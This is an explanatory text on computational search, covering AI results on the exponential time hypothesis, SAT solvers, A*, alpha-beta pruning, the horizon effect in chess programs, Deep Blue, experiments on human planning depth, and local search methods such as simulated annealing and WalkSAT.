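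AI systems settled several related questions in the autumn of 2026, but P versus NP was still open when Fortnow wrote about it on 3 December. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which held that every method for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. 3-SAT is the version of satisfiability in which each part of the formula offers three alternatives, such as "p or not-q or r". An internal Claude model found Anthropic's method with no human input, according to *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

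The new methods are still slow. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the exponent in OpenAI's method grows roughly as n log log n / √(log n), which is only a little slower than n. The method also gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest tour of a set of cities, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Stefan Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the method remains an exhaustive search for every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every formula a computer could store.

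In November both companies proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP about how many additions and multiplications certain calculations need. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow wrote that P versus NP remained far out of reach for both people and machines. But the theorist Scott Aaronson wrote that "a proof of P ≠ NP is not far", as Basu and Sabin (2026) reported in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*. Both think P ≠ NP is probably true. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson put his confidence at 96%, after lowering it from 97% to 95% following the October result and raising it slightly following the November one.

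### The worst case and the typical case

A proof that P ≠ NP would mean that every quick method for an NP-complete problem fails on some inputs. Those inputs might rarely come up, so the proof would not show that most real problems are hard. Fortnow notes that P ≠ NP could be true while programs for satisfiability work well on the problems people care about.

Suppose a formula has 100 true-or-false variables. The first must be true, and each later variable must be true if the one before it is. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to assign the values, and a machine that checks 10¹⁸ a second would need about 40,000 years to try them all. A program that starts with the first variable and works out each of the others in turn finds the only solution in 100 steps.

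Modern satisfiability solvers combine this kind of deduction with guessing. A solver picks a value for one variable and works out what follows. If it reaches a contradiction, it traces which guesses caused it and adds a rule forbidding that combination. In a formula with 100 variables, a rule that forbids one combination of three values eliminates an eighth of all the candidates, or 2⁹⁷. Engineers use such solvers to check circuits and software, on formulas far too large for exhaustive search. The solvers probably work partly because people design circuits and programs in parts, so most variables directly affect only a few others.

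Typical inputs are not always easy, though. Encryption designers deliberately look for problems that are hard for almost every key. Basu and Sabin point out that even if P ≠ NP were proved, AI might still find shortcuts for the particular problems that encryption relies on. A proof that P = NP might not break encryption in practice either, because the method might be too slow to use.

Another way to cope with the explosion is to accept a good answer instead of the best one. Shannon observed that solutions often vary in quality, and that people might be satisfied with a machine that designed good electrical filters, even if the filters were not always the best possible.

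All these methods leave most candidates unexamined. If the imaginary machine spent three minutes on its first chess move, it could examine about two in every 10¹⁰⁰ of Shannon's lines. It would have to choose those lines in a fixed order, at random or by estimating which moves look promising.

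## Guiding and pruning the search tree, 1958 to 1997

A search program can save work by examining promising candidates first and by skipping whole branches. Some of these methods are guaranteed to keep the best answer, while others usually keep it.

### Best-first search and A*

Breadth-first search explores the grid in order of distance from the start, wherever the goal is. Best-first search explores whichever square looks closest to the goal. Newell and Simon found a rudimentary form of it in the Logic Theorist. A best-first program keeps a list of squares it has reached but not yet explored. When the way ahead is blocked, it takes the next square from the list, so it doesn't get stuck against the wall as the robot did.

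A program that considers only the distance remaining takes no account of how long its route already is. Three researchers at the Stanford Research Institute corrected this with an algorithm called A*. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, gave each candidate n the score

f(n) = g(n) + h(n).

Here g(n) is the cost of the cheapest route found so far from the start to n, and h(n) is a heuristic estimate of the cost from n to the goal. Their sum estimates the cost of the best complete route through n. The procedure has four steps:

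1. Put the start on a list of open squares.
2. Take the open square with the lowest f. If the goal is among those tied for lowest, take the goal.
3. If this square is the goal, stop and return the route to it.
4. Otherwise, mark the square as closed and add its neighbours to the list with their scores. If this gives a cheaper route to a square already reached, record the cheaper route and reopen the square if it was closed. Go back to step 2.

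On the grid, every move adds 1 to the path length, and h is the distance to the goal ignoring the wall. The robot starts at (1,4), where f = 0 + 4 = 4. The square to its right also has f = 1 + 3 = 4, while the squares above and below have f = 1 + 5 = 6. A* therefore explores (2,4) next, where the wall blocks the way. It adds (2,5) and (2,3), both with f = 2 + 4 = 6, so four open squares are now tied.

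Suppose the program settles ties by taking the square with the smaller h, and then by the usual order of moves. It takes (2,5) and continues over the top of the wall to the goal, along squares that all have f = 6. It has explored six squares. Breadth-first search explores all 15 squares that are less than six moves from the start. (With unlucky ties, A* would explore nine.)

Both programs return a route of six moves, but the breadth-first robot goes up and then right, while the A* robot goes right and then up. The heuristic saved work and also changed which of the equally short routes the robot takes.

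A heuristic is admissible if it never overestimates the remaining distance to the goal. The grid estimate is admissible because a wall can only make a route longer. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael used the airline distance between two cities as an example, since no road between them can be shorter. They proved that A* always finds a shortest route if its heuristic is admissible.

The proof is by contradiction. Let C be the cost of the cheapest route, and suppose A* is about to stop with a route that costs more than C. A* has not finished exploring the cheapest route, so some square n on that route is still open, and A* has already found the cheapest way to reach n. Since h(n) is no more than the true remaining cost, f(n) is no more than C. At the goal h is zero, so the goal's f is the cost of the route found, which is more than C. But A* takes the open square with the lowest f, so it would have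 taken n before the goal.

The proof also requires that A* eventually stops, which it does if a route exists and every move costs at least some fixed positive amount. If h is zero everywhere and all moves cost the same, A* becomes breadth-first search. A* usually explores less with a higher estimate, as long as the estimate remains admissible.

Weighted A* explores fewer squares but no longer guarantees the shortest route. It uses f = g + w × h, where w is greater than 1, to give more priority to squares that seem near the goal. By the same argument as before, g + w × h is at most w × C for the open square n on the shortest route, so the route that the program returns is at most w times as long as the shortest one.

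The loss shows up if we move the robot's start to the bottom left corner, (1,1), and leave the goal at (5,4). The shortest route then runs through the lower gap and takes seven moves. With w = 3, the program first goes up the left side of the wall, because each step upwards reduces h. At (2,4) it meets the wall again. Going over the top gets a better score than returning to the squares near the start, so the robot takes nine moves, which is within the guaranteed maximum of 21.

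| Method | Squares explored from (1,4) | Moves | Squares explored from (1,1) | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first | 15 | 6 | 19 | 7 |
| A* | 6 | 6 | 13 | 7 |
| Weighted A*, w = 3 | 6 | 6 | 10 | 9 |

### Alpha-beta: pruning that keeps the answer

In a two-player game, a program has to allow for an opponent who wants the opposite result. Samuel's checkers program did this by working back from the positions at the end of its look-ahead, taking the highest score on its own turns and assuming that the opponent would take the lowest on theirs. The method is called minimax, after these minimum and maximum scores.

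Suppose the program has three possible moves and the opponent has three replies to each. The table gives the score after each reply.

| Program's move | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Score if the opponent plays best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| C | 8 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

The program examines all three replies to A and finds that A guarantees it at least 5. It then looks at the first reply to B, which scores 3. The opponent can hold B to 3 or less, so B is worse than A whatever the other two replies score, and the program skips them. The first reply to C scores 8, so C could still be better than A, but the second scores 4 and rules C out. The program chooses A after looking at six of the nine positions, and it would have made the same choice after looking at all nine.

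This is alpha-beta pruning. Alpha is the score the program can already guarantee, 5 in this example, and beta is the limit the opponent can already place on the program's score. In deeper trees the program uses both, abandoning a branch as soon as one of the players would avoid it. *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning* (Marsland, 1986) traces the idea to 1958 or earlier, when John McCarthy's group at MIT seems to have had it.

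The saving depends on the order in which the program examines moves. If it had looked at the second reply to C first, it would have needed only five positions. If it had examined B, then C, then A, and had always looked at the opponent's best reply last, it would have needed all nine and still chosen A. With alpha-beta, a bad order wastes time but does not lower the score of the chosen move, although it can affect which move is chosen when several have the same score.

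Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore proved in 1975 how much the best possible order saves. With b moves at every turn and a look-ahead of d turns, alpha-beta must examine at least

b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

final positions, where the brackets round d/2 up in the first term and down in the second. To establish the score, the program needs to show two things. One is that it can get at least that much, for which it needs one good move at each of its own turns and every possible reply. The other is that the opponent can stop it getting more, for which it needs all of its own moves and one good reply to each. When d is even, each part takes b^(d/2) positions. The line in which both sides play their best belongs to both parts, so we subtract one. For the small tree, this gives 3 + 3 − 1 = 5.

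If each chess position has 35 possible moves, looking ahead six turns, three by each player, leads to 35⁶, or about 1.8 billion, final positions. With perfect move ordering, alpha-beta evaluates only 2 × 35³ − 1 = 85,749 of them. The effective branching factor falls from 35 to roughly its square root, 5.9.

A program doesn't know the best move before it searches, so it guesses which moves to try first. Chess programs try captures early, because a capture often refutes a bad move. They also give priority to moves that have just refuted another line, which programmers call killer moves. A wrong guess slows the search but doesn't change its result, because the program still skips only branches that it has proved irrelevant.

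### Pruning that can lose the answer

Forward pruning drops branches because they look bad, without proving that they are. A chess program might consider only the ten most promising moves in each position. Unlike alpha-beta, this can reduce the work below the Knuth-Moore minimum. Marsland judged such methods generally unreliable, because the program may discard a key move near the start of a line and never search what follows it.

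Beam search applies the same idea to a whole layer of the tree. It extends each candidate it has kept by one step, keeps the best k results, and discards the rest for good. The number k is the beam width. The work grows in proportion to the depth instead of exponentially.

This can fail on the grid. Suppose the robot starts at (2,3), beside the wall, the goal is at (5,4), and the upper gap is blocked. The robot must then use the lower gap, and its shortest route takes eight moves. The program scores each square by its distance from the goal, ignoring the wall, and drops any square it has generated before.

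With a beam of one, the program compares three first moves. Going up to (2,4) gives a score of 3, while going down to (2,2) or left to (1,3) gives 5. It keeps (2,4) and discards the others, including (2,2), the first step of the shortest route. It then explores the top left corner, runs out of new squares and reports that there is no route. Breadth-first search and A* would both have found a route.

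A beam of two also fails. It keeps (2,2) at first, but the next square on the route, (2,1), scores 6 and loses its place to two squares near the blocked gap that score 4. With a beam of three, whether the robot reaches its goal depends on the order in which the program tries moves. If it tries "down" before "left", it keeps (2,1) and finds the eight-move route. If it tries "left" first, (1,2), which also scores 6, takes the last place and the search fails. In breadth-first search, the order of moves affected only which gap the robot used when both were equally good.

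In chess, sacrifices are the moves most at risk of being pruned. *Chess as Problem Solving*, Hans Berliner's 1974 doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon, gives an extreme example in which White gives up the queen and forces checkmate nine moves later. A rule that pruned moves that lose material would discard the winning move immediately.

Other forward-pruning rules fail in quieter positions. Some programs stopped exploring a line near the end of their look-ahead if its score was already poor for the side that had just moved, on the assumption that the opponent's reply would make it worse. That assumption is false in chess positions where every available move leaves the player worse off than passing would, so the program can discard a good line.

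### The horizon effect

Alpha-beta is safe only in that it gives the same answer as a full search to the same depth. That answer may still be wrong because the search stopped too soon. In *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, Berliner (1973) called one such failure the horizon effect.

Chess programs of the time searched to a fixed depth and then scored the position. A score taken in the middle of an exchange of pieces would have been badly misleading, so programs usually followed any further captures until the position was quiet, a step called quiescence search. Because they considered only captures beyond the depth limit, they could improve their scores by delaying a bad outcome past that limit.

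In Berliner's main example, Black is about to trap White's bishop by advancing a pawn. White's program searches three turns ahead, counting each player's turns separately, and then follows only captures. In the first line it examines, White retreats the bishop, Black advances the pawn, and White makes some other move. The capture search then correctly finds that the bishop is lost.

The program then considers pushing one of its own pawns to attack a black knight. Black's best reply is to take the pawn, and White then retreats the bishop. After these three turns Black cannot immediately capture the bishop, so the program scores the line as though it had saved the bishop by giving up a pawn. It plays the pawn move. On its next turn the bishop is still under threat, and the program looks for something else to give up. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row, going from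 well ahead to hopelessly behind.

Searching deeper does not necessarily help. Marsland describes a position in which a white bishop attacks Black's queen, and Black can block the bishop with four pawns, one after another. Each time, the bishop takes the pawn and attacks the queen again, so even a search of eight turns may end with the queen still on the board. The program then scores the line as if giving up four pawns had saved the queen, although Black will still lose it.

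The horizon can also make a program take a gain too early. In another of Berliner's positions, White can use its bishop to make sure a pawn safely becomes a queen, but the preparation takes more moves than the program searches. The program pushes the pawn immediately, and Black can give up a knight for it. White is still ahead, but winning is much harder.

To an onlooker, the first of these programs might seem to be panicking and the last one impatient. Both were choosing moves that raised the score at the end of their look-ahead, as they were programmed to do. Berliner wrote that, for the program, "anything that is not detectable at evaluation time does not exist". The working definition of goal-directed behaviour needs care here, because the program does steer round obstacles to reach a high score three turns ahead, but doing so can lead it away from winning the game.

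Richard Greenblatt, whose chess program was the first to attract wide attention, had tried searching the program's current preferred line two turns deeper. This exposed the delayed loss of the bishop, but not threats that take longer to carry out. Berliner concluded that moving the horizon would not solve the problem, and proposed applying the same search rules along the whole line instead of changing them at a fixed depth.

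### Brute force and Deep Blue

Berliner argued more broadly that nobody could extend the chess programs of the early 1970s to master level. They had hardly improved between 1968 and 1973, and the best of them looked about five turns ahead, whereas he thought a master had to see 14 or more at least once a game. Newell and Simon also doubted brute force, in their case because its results so far had been modest, though they granted that no theory ruled it out.

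Berliner's alternative was CAPS-II, a program that used descriptions of threats and defences to decide which moves to consider. It considered so few that its branching factor was only 1.5 to 3, and it regularly searched ten turns ahead. It solved some tactical problems that other programs could not, but it did not play complete games well.

Competition results favoured programs that searched every move. At the 1980 world computer championship in Linz, Belle, which used special hardware to do this, tied with Chaos, one of the last highly selective programs, and then won the playoff convincingly. Marsland's later survey, *Computer Chess and Search*, calls this perhaps the best evidence up to then that deeper search can more than make up for missing knowledge. The 1983 champion, Cray Blitz, had also begun as a selective program, but its programmers largely gave up forward pruning once they had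 a faster computer.

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ in a six-game match. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, wrote that Deep Blue considered 200 million positions a second and Kasparov about two.

Newell and Simon had been wrong about what fast search could achieve, but "brute force" is a misleading name for Deep Blue's method, because most of the search's power came from skipping positions that provably did not need to be examined. Deep Blue could examine about 36 billion positions in three minutes. With 35 moves available at each turn, that is enough to look not quite seven turns ahead without pruning, or about 13 with alpha-beta and perfect move ordering.

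Deep Blue also searched more deeply along lines containing forcing moves, such as checks, and lines in which one reply was clearly better than all the others. These are often the lines in which a fixed depth limit causes the worst mistakes. The design team had found with an earlier machine, Deep Thought 2, that a program should become more selective as it searches deeper. They had also found that the scoring formula had to include some long-term features of a position that no feasible search would reveal.

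Deep Thought 2 examined 3 to 5 million positions a second, so Deep Blue was roughly 40 to 70 times faster. Even with perfect move ordering, that speed alone would have let it search little more than two turns deeper. Berliner was right that a deeper fixed limit does not remove the horizon effect, but it seems that a program can play better than any human without removing it, as long as the resulting mistakes become rare enough.

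Newell and Simon's account of human players held up better. If Kasparov examined two positions a second, he looked at about 360 in three minutes, yet he won one game and drew three in his 1997 match against Deep Blue. A person who considers so few positions must be ignoring nearly all the possible ones, and psychologists have since tried to measure how players do this.

### How people prune

A person planning a sequence of choices could stop considering any sequence as soon as it leads to a bad outcome. Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, tested whether people do this even when it costs them money.

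The 46 participants moved between six boxes on a screen by pressing one of two keys. From each box, the keys led to two other boxes, and each move won or lost a fixed sum. Most moves were worth −20, +20 or +140 pence, but a few produced a large loss of 70, 100 or 140 pence, depending on the participant's group. After practising until they knew the layout, participants had to make between two and eight moves and earn as much as possible. Eight moves allow 2⁸ = 256 sequences.

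Some of the large losses led to the gain of 140. In the group with losses of 140, an equally good sequence always avoided the large loss, so avoiding it did no harm. In the group with losses of 70, avoiding it could leave a person worse off, because losing 70 to win 140 is a net gain of 70.

When only three moves remained and the loss came first, people in the 70-pence group often took the loss and collected the gain. But when the same three moves came at the end of a five-move problem, they tended to avoid the loss. This suggests that they could do the sum and were willing to accept the loss, but did not always look past it when there was more to work out.

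Huys and colleagues compared several mathematical models of these choices. A model in which people considered every sequence to its end correctly predicted 77% of choices. The best model predicted 91%. In that model, people might stop exploring after any move, but were more likely to stop after a large loss. This tendency appeared in 40 of the 46 participants. It was about as strong in the groups where it cost money as in the group where it did not, so people did not seem to be adjusting it to the task.

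One alternative explanation is that people dislike losses more than they like gains. The participants did give losses about 1.4 times as much weight as equal gains, but the evidence for pruning remained after the researchers allowed for this. That evidence is still indirect, because nobody observed a line of thought stopping and the 91% figure describes choices that the researchers had also used to fit the model.

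The best model also needed a second influence, which drew people to one of the boxes. That box usually led to the gain of 140, but only if the person had another move left. With one move left, going there lost 20 pence and the other option gained 20, yet people still went there about 40% of the time. With two or more moves left, going there was usually right and looked like planning.

Pruning of the first kind is unsafe in the same sense as forward pruning in chess. It saves effort by assuming that nothing good follows a large loss. For a three-move problem in the experiment, cutting one such branch nearly halved the number of sequences to consider.

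Another question is whether skilled people search further ahead or just recognise better moves. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, studied a game in which two players try to get four in a row on a board of four rows and nine columns. The game has simple rules but about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ possible unfinished positions.

One model treats each player as a best-first search program that scores positions by counting patterns, such as three pieces in a row, and drops moves that score badly. To reproduce human mistakes, the model adds random noise to its scores and sometimes overlooks a pattern. After being fitted to some of a person's moves, it predicted 40.8% of that person's other moves exactly. The squares the model considered also tended to be the ones people looked at.

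Thirty people then played five sessions each. Their estimated planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, and they overlooked fewer patterns. On average they gained 90 points on the Elo scale, which chess players use to measure strength. In the model, deeper planning accounted for 36 of those points and better attention for 46. The estimates showed no improvement in how people weighed the patterns. Planning depth also rose among 1,000 users of a mobile phone version, and these users did get better at weighing patterns, probably because they started out worse at it.

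The absolute depths are less certain than the changes in depth. The model estimated that most people planned four to six moves ahead, more than they reported and more than earlier studies had found. It often kept searching after its choice was settled, and the estimates fell when van Opheusden and colleagues made it stop earlier. In a separate experiment, people given 20 seconds a move planned deeper than those given five, but they overlooked more patterns and played no better.

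*Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) relates these results to a long debate about whether expertise comes mostly from recognising patterns or from looking ahead. The two may be hard to separate. In a memory test, stronger players were better at reconstructing the patterns that the model uses to score positions. If they also recognise those patterns faster, they can evaluate more positions in the same time and so search deeper.

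People also seem to vary how far they plan. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (2025), participants traced a path on a phone screen to collect up to eight gems without crossing the same point twice. Going to the nearest gem each time solved some puzzles but led to a dead end in others, and participants planned several gems ahead more often when the puzzle required it. Beginners at an unfamiliar game may hardly search at all. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2026) finds that a model with shallow look-ahead describes beginners better than one based on van Opheusden and colleagues' experienced players, who looked about five moves ahead.

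## Hill climbing and simulated annealing: improving one candidate step by step

Tree search builds a candidate one choice at a time. Local search starts with a complete candidate, such as a full tour of cities or a full layout for a circuit, and improves it by making small changes. The program only has to store the current candidate, so it can handle problems with thousands of parts. But it may stop at a poor answer, as the grid robot did when it walked straight up to the wall.

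Hill climbing is the simplest kind of local search. The program scores every candidate in the current candidate's neighbourhood, meaning those it can reach by a single change. If the best of them improves on the current candidate, the program moves to it and repeats the process. Otherwise it stops.

### A row of eight heights

Suppose the candidates are eight places in a row and the objective is to get as high as possible. The table shows where hill climbing ends from each starting place, first with steps of one place and then with steps of up to three.

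| Starting place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height there | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Final height, steps of one | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Final height, steps of up to three | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

If the program moves one place at a time, it reaches the 5 from any start in the left half and the 9 from any start in the right half. A peak's basin is the set of starts that lead to it, so each peak here has a basin of four places. If the program can move up to three places at a time, it can go from the 5 to the 6 and then to the 9. Steps of up to two places would not be enough, because the four places within two steps of the 5 are all lower.

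The heights are the same in both cases. Whether a candidate is a local optimum depends on which other candidates count as its neighbours, so the start and the neighbourhood decide the result as much as the objective does. The first program has the same objective as the one that always reaches the 9, but someone who saw the first program settle on the 5 several times might conclude that it was looking for a height of 5.

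The order in which a program generates neighbours can also affect where it ends up. The fifth place has height 2, and both its neighbours are higher. A program that moves to the higher neighbour goes right and reaches the 9, while one that takes the first improvement it finds, and looks left first, ends on the 5.

Larger neighbourhoods remove false peaks but take longer to examine. If a candidate consists of 100 yes-or-no choices, it has 100 neighbours that differ in one choice, and 166,750 that differ in up to three. If any number of choices can change at once, every other candidate is a neighbour and the program has to search exhaustively.

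### Tours, plateaus and ridges

In the travelling salesman problem, a candidate is a tour that visits every city once and returns to the start. A common way to change a tour is the 2-opt move, which removes two links and reconnects the tour with the section between them reversed. Twenty cities have about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible tours, but each tour has only 170 neighbours that one 2-opt move can reach.

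Suppose four towns lie at the corners of a rectangle 4 km wide and 2 km high. Going clockwise from the bottom left, they are A, D, C and B. The tour A–C–B–D crosses itself and is 12.94 km long. Reversing the section C–B gives A–B–C–D, which follows the edge of the rectangle and is 12 km long.

Now we add a fifth town, E, halfway across the rectangle and 1.2 km above the lower side. The best tour visits E between the upper towns, C and D, and is 12.31 km long. If the program starts with E between A and B, its tour is 12.66 km. The shortest of this tour's five 2-opt neighbours is 12.96 km, so the program stops. A different kind of move, which shifts one town to another position in the tour, would reach the best tour in one step.

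Hill climbing can also stop on a plateau, where the best neighbours score the same as the current candidate. In a row with heights 1, 3, 3, 3, 5, a program that starts on the 1 stops at the first 3. Programmers therefore often allow sideways steps, but limit their number so that the program does not move back and forth indefinitely.

A ridge causes a similar problem when a program changes only one number at a time. Suppose a candidate is a pair of whole numbers (x, y) with the score x + y − 3|x − y|. At (2,2) the score is 4. Changing either number by one gives 2 or less, so the program stops, although (3,3) scores 6 and (4,4) scores 8. A program that can change both numbers together climbs without difficulty. (Gradient descent adjusts all the numbers at once.)

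### Why restarts are not enough

The obvious remedy for a bad start is to try another. On the row, half the starts lead to the 9, so the chance that ten random starts all miss it is 1 in 1,024.

Random restarts work badly when a problem has many parts. Suppose a candidate consists of 30 such rows, with one place chosen in each, and the score is the total height. Each change moves the choice in one row by one place. A random start leads to the best total only if it falls in the right half of every row, which happens about once in a billion attempts. The best of a thousand restarts would typically get 23 or 24 of the 30 rows right. Each restart resets every row, including those the program had already got right.

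### From Metropolis to simulated annealing

Another remedy is to let the program sometimes accept a worse candidate. The standard rule comes from physics. In *Equation of State Calculations by Fast Computing Machines*, Metropolis, Rosenbluth and colleagues (1953) wanted to calculate properties such as the pressure of a substance made of interacting molecules. At temperature T, an arrangement of the molecules with energy E occurs with a probability proportional to exp(−E/kT), where k is a constant. One could estimate the average pressure by generating arrangements at random and weighting each by this probability. But in a dense substance nearly every random arrangement has a weight close to zero, so the computer would spend almost all its time on arrangements that barely affect the average.

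Their method starts from one arrangement and moves one particle a short random distance. If the energy falls or stays the same, the computer keeps the move. If the energy rises by ΔE, the computer keeps the move with probability exp(−ΔE/kT) and otherwise puts the particle back.

This rule makes arrangements appear in the right proportions. Suppose one arrangement has ΔE more energy than another, and the program is equally likely to propose a move in either direction between them. It always accepts the move to lower energy, and accepts the move to higher energy with probability exp(−ΔE/kT). The two moves happen equally often only when the higher-energy arrangement is exp(−ΔE/kT) times as common as the lower-energy one, which is the ratio physics requires.

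Metropolis and colleagues also noticed that the size of the step needs care. If the steps are too long, the computer rejects most of them, and if they are too short, the arrangement hardly changes. In their own calculation, with 224 hard discs, it rejected about half. (Hard discs cannot overlap, so a move either costs nothing or is forbidden, and this first calculation never needed the exponential rule.)

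Thirty years later, three researchers at IBM used the rule to look for the best arrangement instead of an average. Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi (1983), in *Optimization by Simulated Annealing*, replaced the energy with any objective to be lowered. T became a number in the same units as the objective, with no physical meaning. The probability of accepting a change that makes the score worse by Δ is then

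exp(−Δ/T).

On the row of heights, the program must go down from the 5 to the 4 and then to the 2 before it can climb towards the 9. The two steps lose 1 and 2, so the chance of accepting both is exp(−1/T) × exp(−2/T) = exp(−3/T). Going back from the 9 to the 2 means losing 3 and then 4, so the chance of accepting both of those steps is exp(−7/T). The last column shows the average number of steps the program proposes before it gets from the 5 to the 6, if it is equally likely to propose left or right each time.

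| T | Accepts both steps from 5 down to 2 | Accepts both steps from 9 down to 2 | Average proposals to get from 5 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 2.7 | 1 in 10 | 34 |
| 1 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 1,100 | 130 |
| 0.25 | 1 in 163,000 | 1 in 1.4 trillion | 660,000 |

Lowering the temperature keeps the program on the highest peak, the 9, for more of the time, but makes it slower to get there. At T = 3 the program crosses the valley easily in both directions, and in the long run it spends only 38% of its time on the 9. At T = 1 it spends 82% of its time there. At T = 0.25 it spends over 99.9% of its time there, but if it starts on the 5 it takes a very long time to leave.

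Simulated annealing therefore starts at a high temperature and lowers it gradually. It is named after a treatment of metals and crystals. A melted substance can form a regular crystal if it cools slowly, but tends to set with many defects, or as a glass, if it cools quickly. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compared ordinary hill climbing to the fastest possible cooling, since hill climbing is equivalent to using T = 0 from the start.

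Annealing also works with the 30 rows. The rule depends only on the change in the total, and each step changes only one row, so each row can cross its own valley without disturbing the others. At T = 1, about ten thousand proposed steps would give nearly every row time to cross, whereas restarts would need about a billion complete climbs.

The random choice is useful but not essential. In a variant called threshold accepting, the program accepts any step that doesn't lower the score by more than a set limit. With a limit of 2, it can go from the 5 to the 4 and then the 2. Once it reaches the 9, it can step down to the 7 at the end of the row but not to the 6, so it cannot return to the left half. Lowering the limit to zero then leaves it on the 9.

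### The IBM experiments

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tried annealing on the design of real computers. In the first test, they divided a microprocessor with about 5,000 logic gates between two chips. Each signal that crosses between chips needs a pin on both, so the objective was to use few pins while keeping the chips about the same size. To generate a neighbouring candidate, the program picked a gate at random and proposed moving it to the other chip.

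The temperature started at 10, where the program accepted almost every move, and fell by 10% at each stage. The program stayed at each temperature until it had accepted about ten moves per gate or had made a very large number of attempts. It stopped when it failed to accept that many moves at three temperatures in a row.

A random division needed about 3,000 pins on each chip. Accepting only improvements reduced this to between 677 and 730 over several runs. Annealing produced chips with 353 and 321 pins. When the researchers made a modest change to the objective and stopped penalising size differences of less than 100 gates, annealing reduced the counts to 271 and 183.

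In the second test, the program arranged 98 chips on a module with 100 sites by swapping the contents of two sites at a time. The objective combined wire length with a penalty for crowding the wires together. After 250,000 attempted swaps, which took 12 minutes, the worst crowding was about 30% lower and the estimated wire length about 10% lower than in the engineers' layout.

The chips settled into place in two phases. At high temperatures, chips with related functions gathered into groups, in an overall arrangement quite unlike the engineers'. At lower temperatures, the groups stayed in the same regions while the details within them changed. The same happened with a tour of 400 cities in nine clusters. The program first eliminated unnecessary long trips between clusters, then fixed the order of the remaining ones, and finally settled the routes within each cluster. Nobody programmed it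 to divide the problem this way. It settles the large features first because large changes in score are possible only at high temperatures.

The program used the same section-reversing moves as 2-opt on problems with up to 6,000 randomly scattered cities. Its tours averaged at most 0.95 units per step, compared with 1.12 for a program that always goes to the nearest unvisited city. At the time, the largest published problem of this kind with a proven best solution had 318 cities.

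These tests compared annealing with rather weak methods. Always going to the nearest city is crude, and the descent program for the microprocessor began from a random start. On the module, the program's layout scored better than the engineers' layout, but the engineers may have had good reasons for accepting longer wires. They had probably put certain chips in the crowded centre because their timing was critical, and the program's objective gave those chips no special weight. Still, the microprocessor test is good evidence that accepting some worse candidates helps, because the annealing and descent programs had the same objective and neighbourhood.

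Kirkpatrick and colleagues did not think it worthwhile to look for the best design. They compared these problems to certain disordered magnets, in which the atoms pull on each other in incompatible ways and no arrangement satisfies them all. Such magnets have many arrangements with nearly the lowest possible energy, and changing one into another usually requires moving many atoms. If circuit design is similar, many good designs score almost equally on the objective, and random early moves may determine which one the program finds.

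### How slowly the temperature must fall

Bruce Hajek worked out exactly when annealing is certain to succeed in the long run. In *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing* (1988), he considered the schedule

T(t) = c / log(1 + t),

where t is the number of steps so far and c is a constant. The probability that the program is at a best candidate approaches 1 if and only if c is at least d*, the depth of the deepest local optimum that is not a best one. The depth of a peak is how far the program must go down before it can get somewhere higher. For the 5 in the row, this is 3.

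The National Academies' *Probability and Algorithms* (1992) gives the intuition. While the program is on the wrong peak, each attempt to escape succeeds with a probability of roughly exp(−d*/T), which becomes (1 + t)^(−d*/c) under the cooling schedule. If c is at least d*, the sum of these probabilities over all steps is infinite, so the program eventually escapes. If c is smaller, the sum is finite, and the program may stay on the wrong peak forever.

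The guarantee is of little practical use because the schedule is so slow. Our row has only eight places, and a program could check them all, but with c = 3 the temperature takes about 163,000 steps to fall to 0.25 and about 10¹³ to fall to 0.1. Halving the temperature squares the number of steps needed.

The IBM schedule lowered the temperature from 10 to 0.1 in about 44 stages, much too quickly to satisfy Hajek's condition. People who use annealing almost always give up the certainty of finding the best answer to get a good one in a reasonable time.

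### Random moves against systematic search

In the 1990s, local search also did well on satisfiability, the problem of setting variables so that each part of a formula, called a clause, is true. The systematic programs of the time guessed the value of one variable after another, and if an early guess was wrong, they could have to search an enormous branch before changing it.

In 1992 Bart Selman, Hector Levesque and David Mitchell introduced a local search program called GSAT. It gives every variable a random value, then repeatedly flips the variable whose flipping leaves the most clauses satisfied, even if the total does not improve. After a fixed number of flips, it starts again from new random values. On hard, randomly generated formulas, GSAT could solve problems about ten times as large as systematic programs could.

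WalkSAT, which Selman, Henry Kautz and Bram Cohen introduced two years later, picks a clause that the current candidate does not satisfy and flips one of its variables. Sometimes it chooses that variable at random, and otherwise it chooses the one whose flip breaks the fewest satisfied clauses. Any solution must differ from the candidate on at least one variable in the chosen clause, so if the clause has three variables, a random flip has at least a one-in-three chance of bringing the candidate closer to that solution. Flipping a variable chosen at random from an entire 1,000-variable formula could have as little as a one-in-1,000 chance.

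The advantage depends on the formula. In the earlier chain of 100 variables, the first must be true, and each later one must be true if the one before it is. If WalkSAT starts with every variable false, it has to make the first one true, which breaks the clause linking the first to the second. To repair that clause, it can make the second true or make the first false again. Both choices leave exactly one clause broken, so they score the same, and the program drifts back and forth along the chain. It needs about 10,000 flips on average, while simple deduction takes 100 steps.

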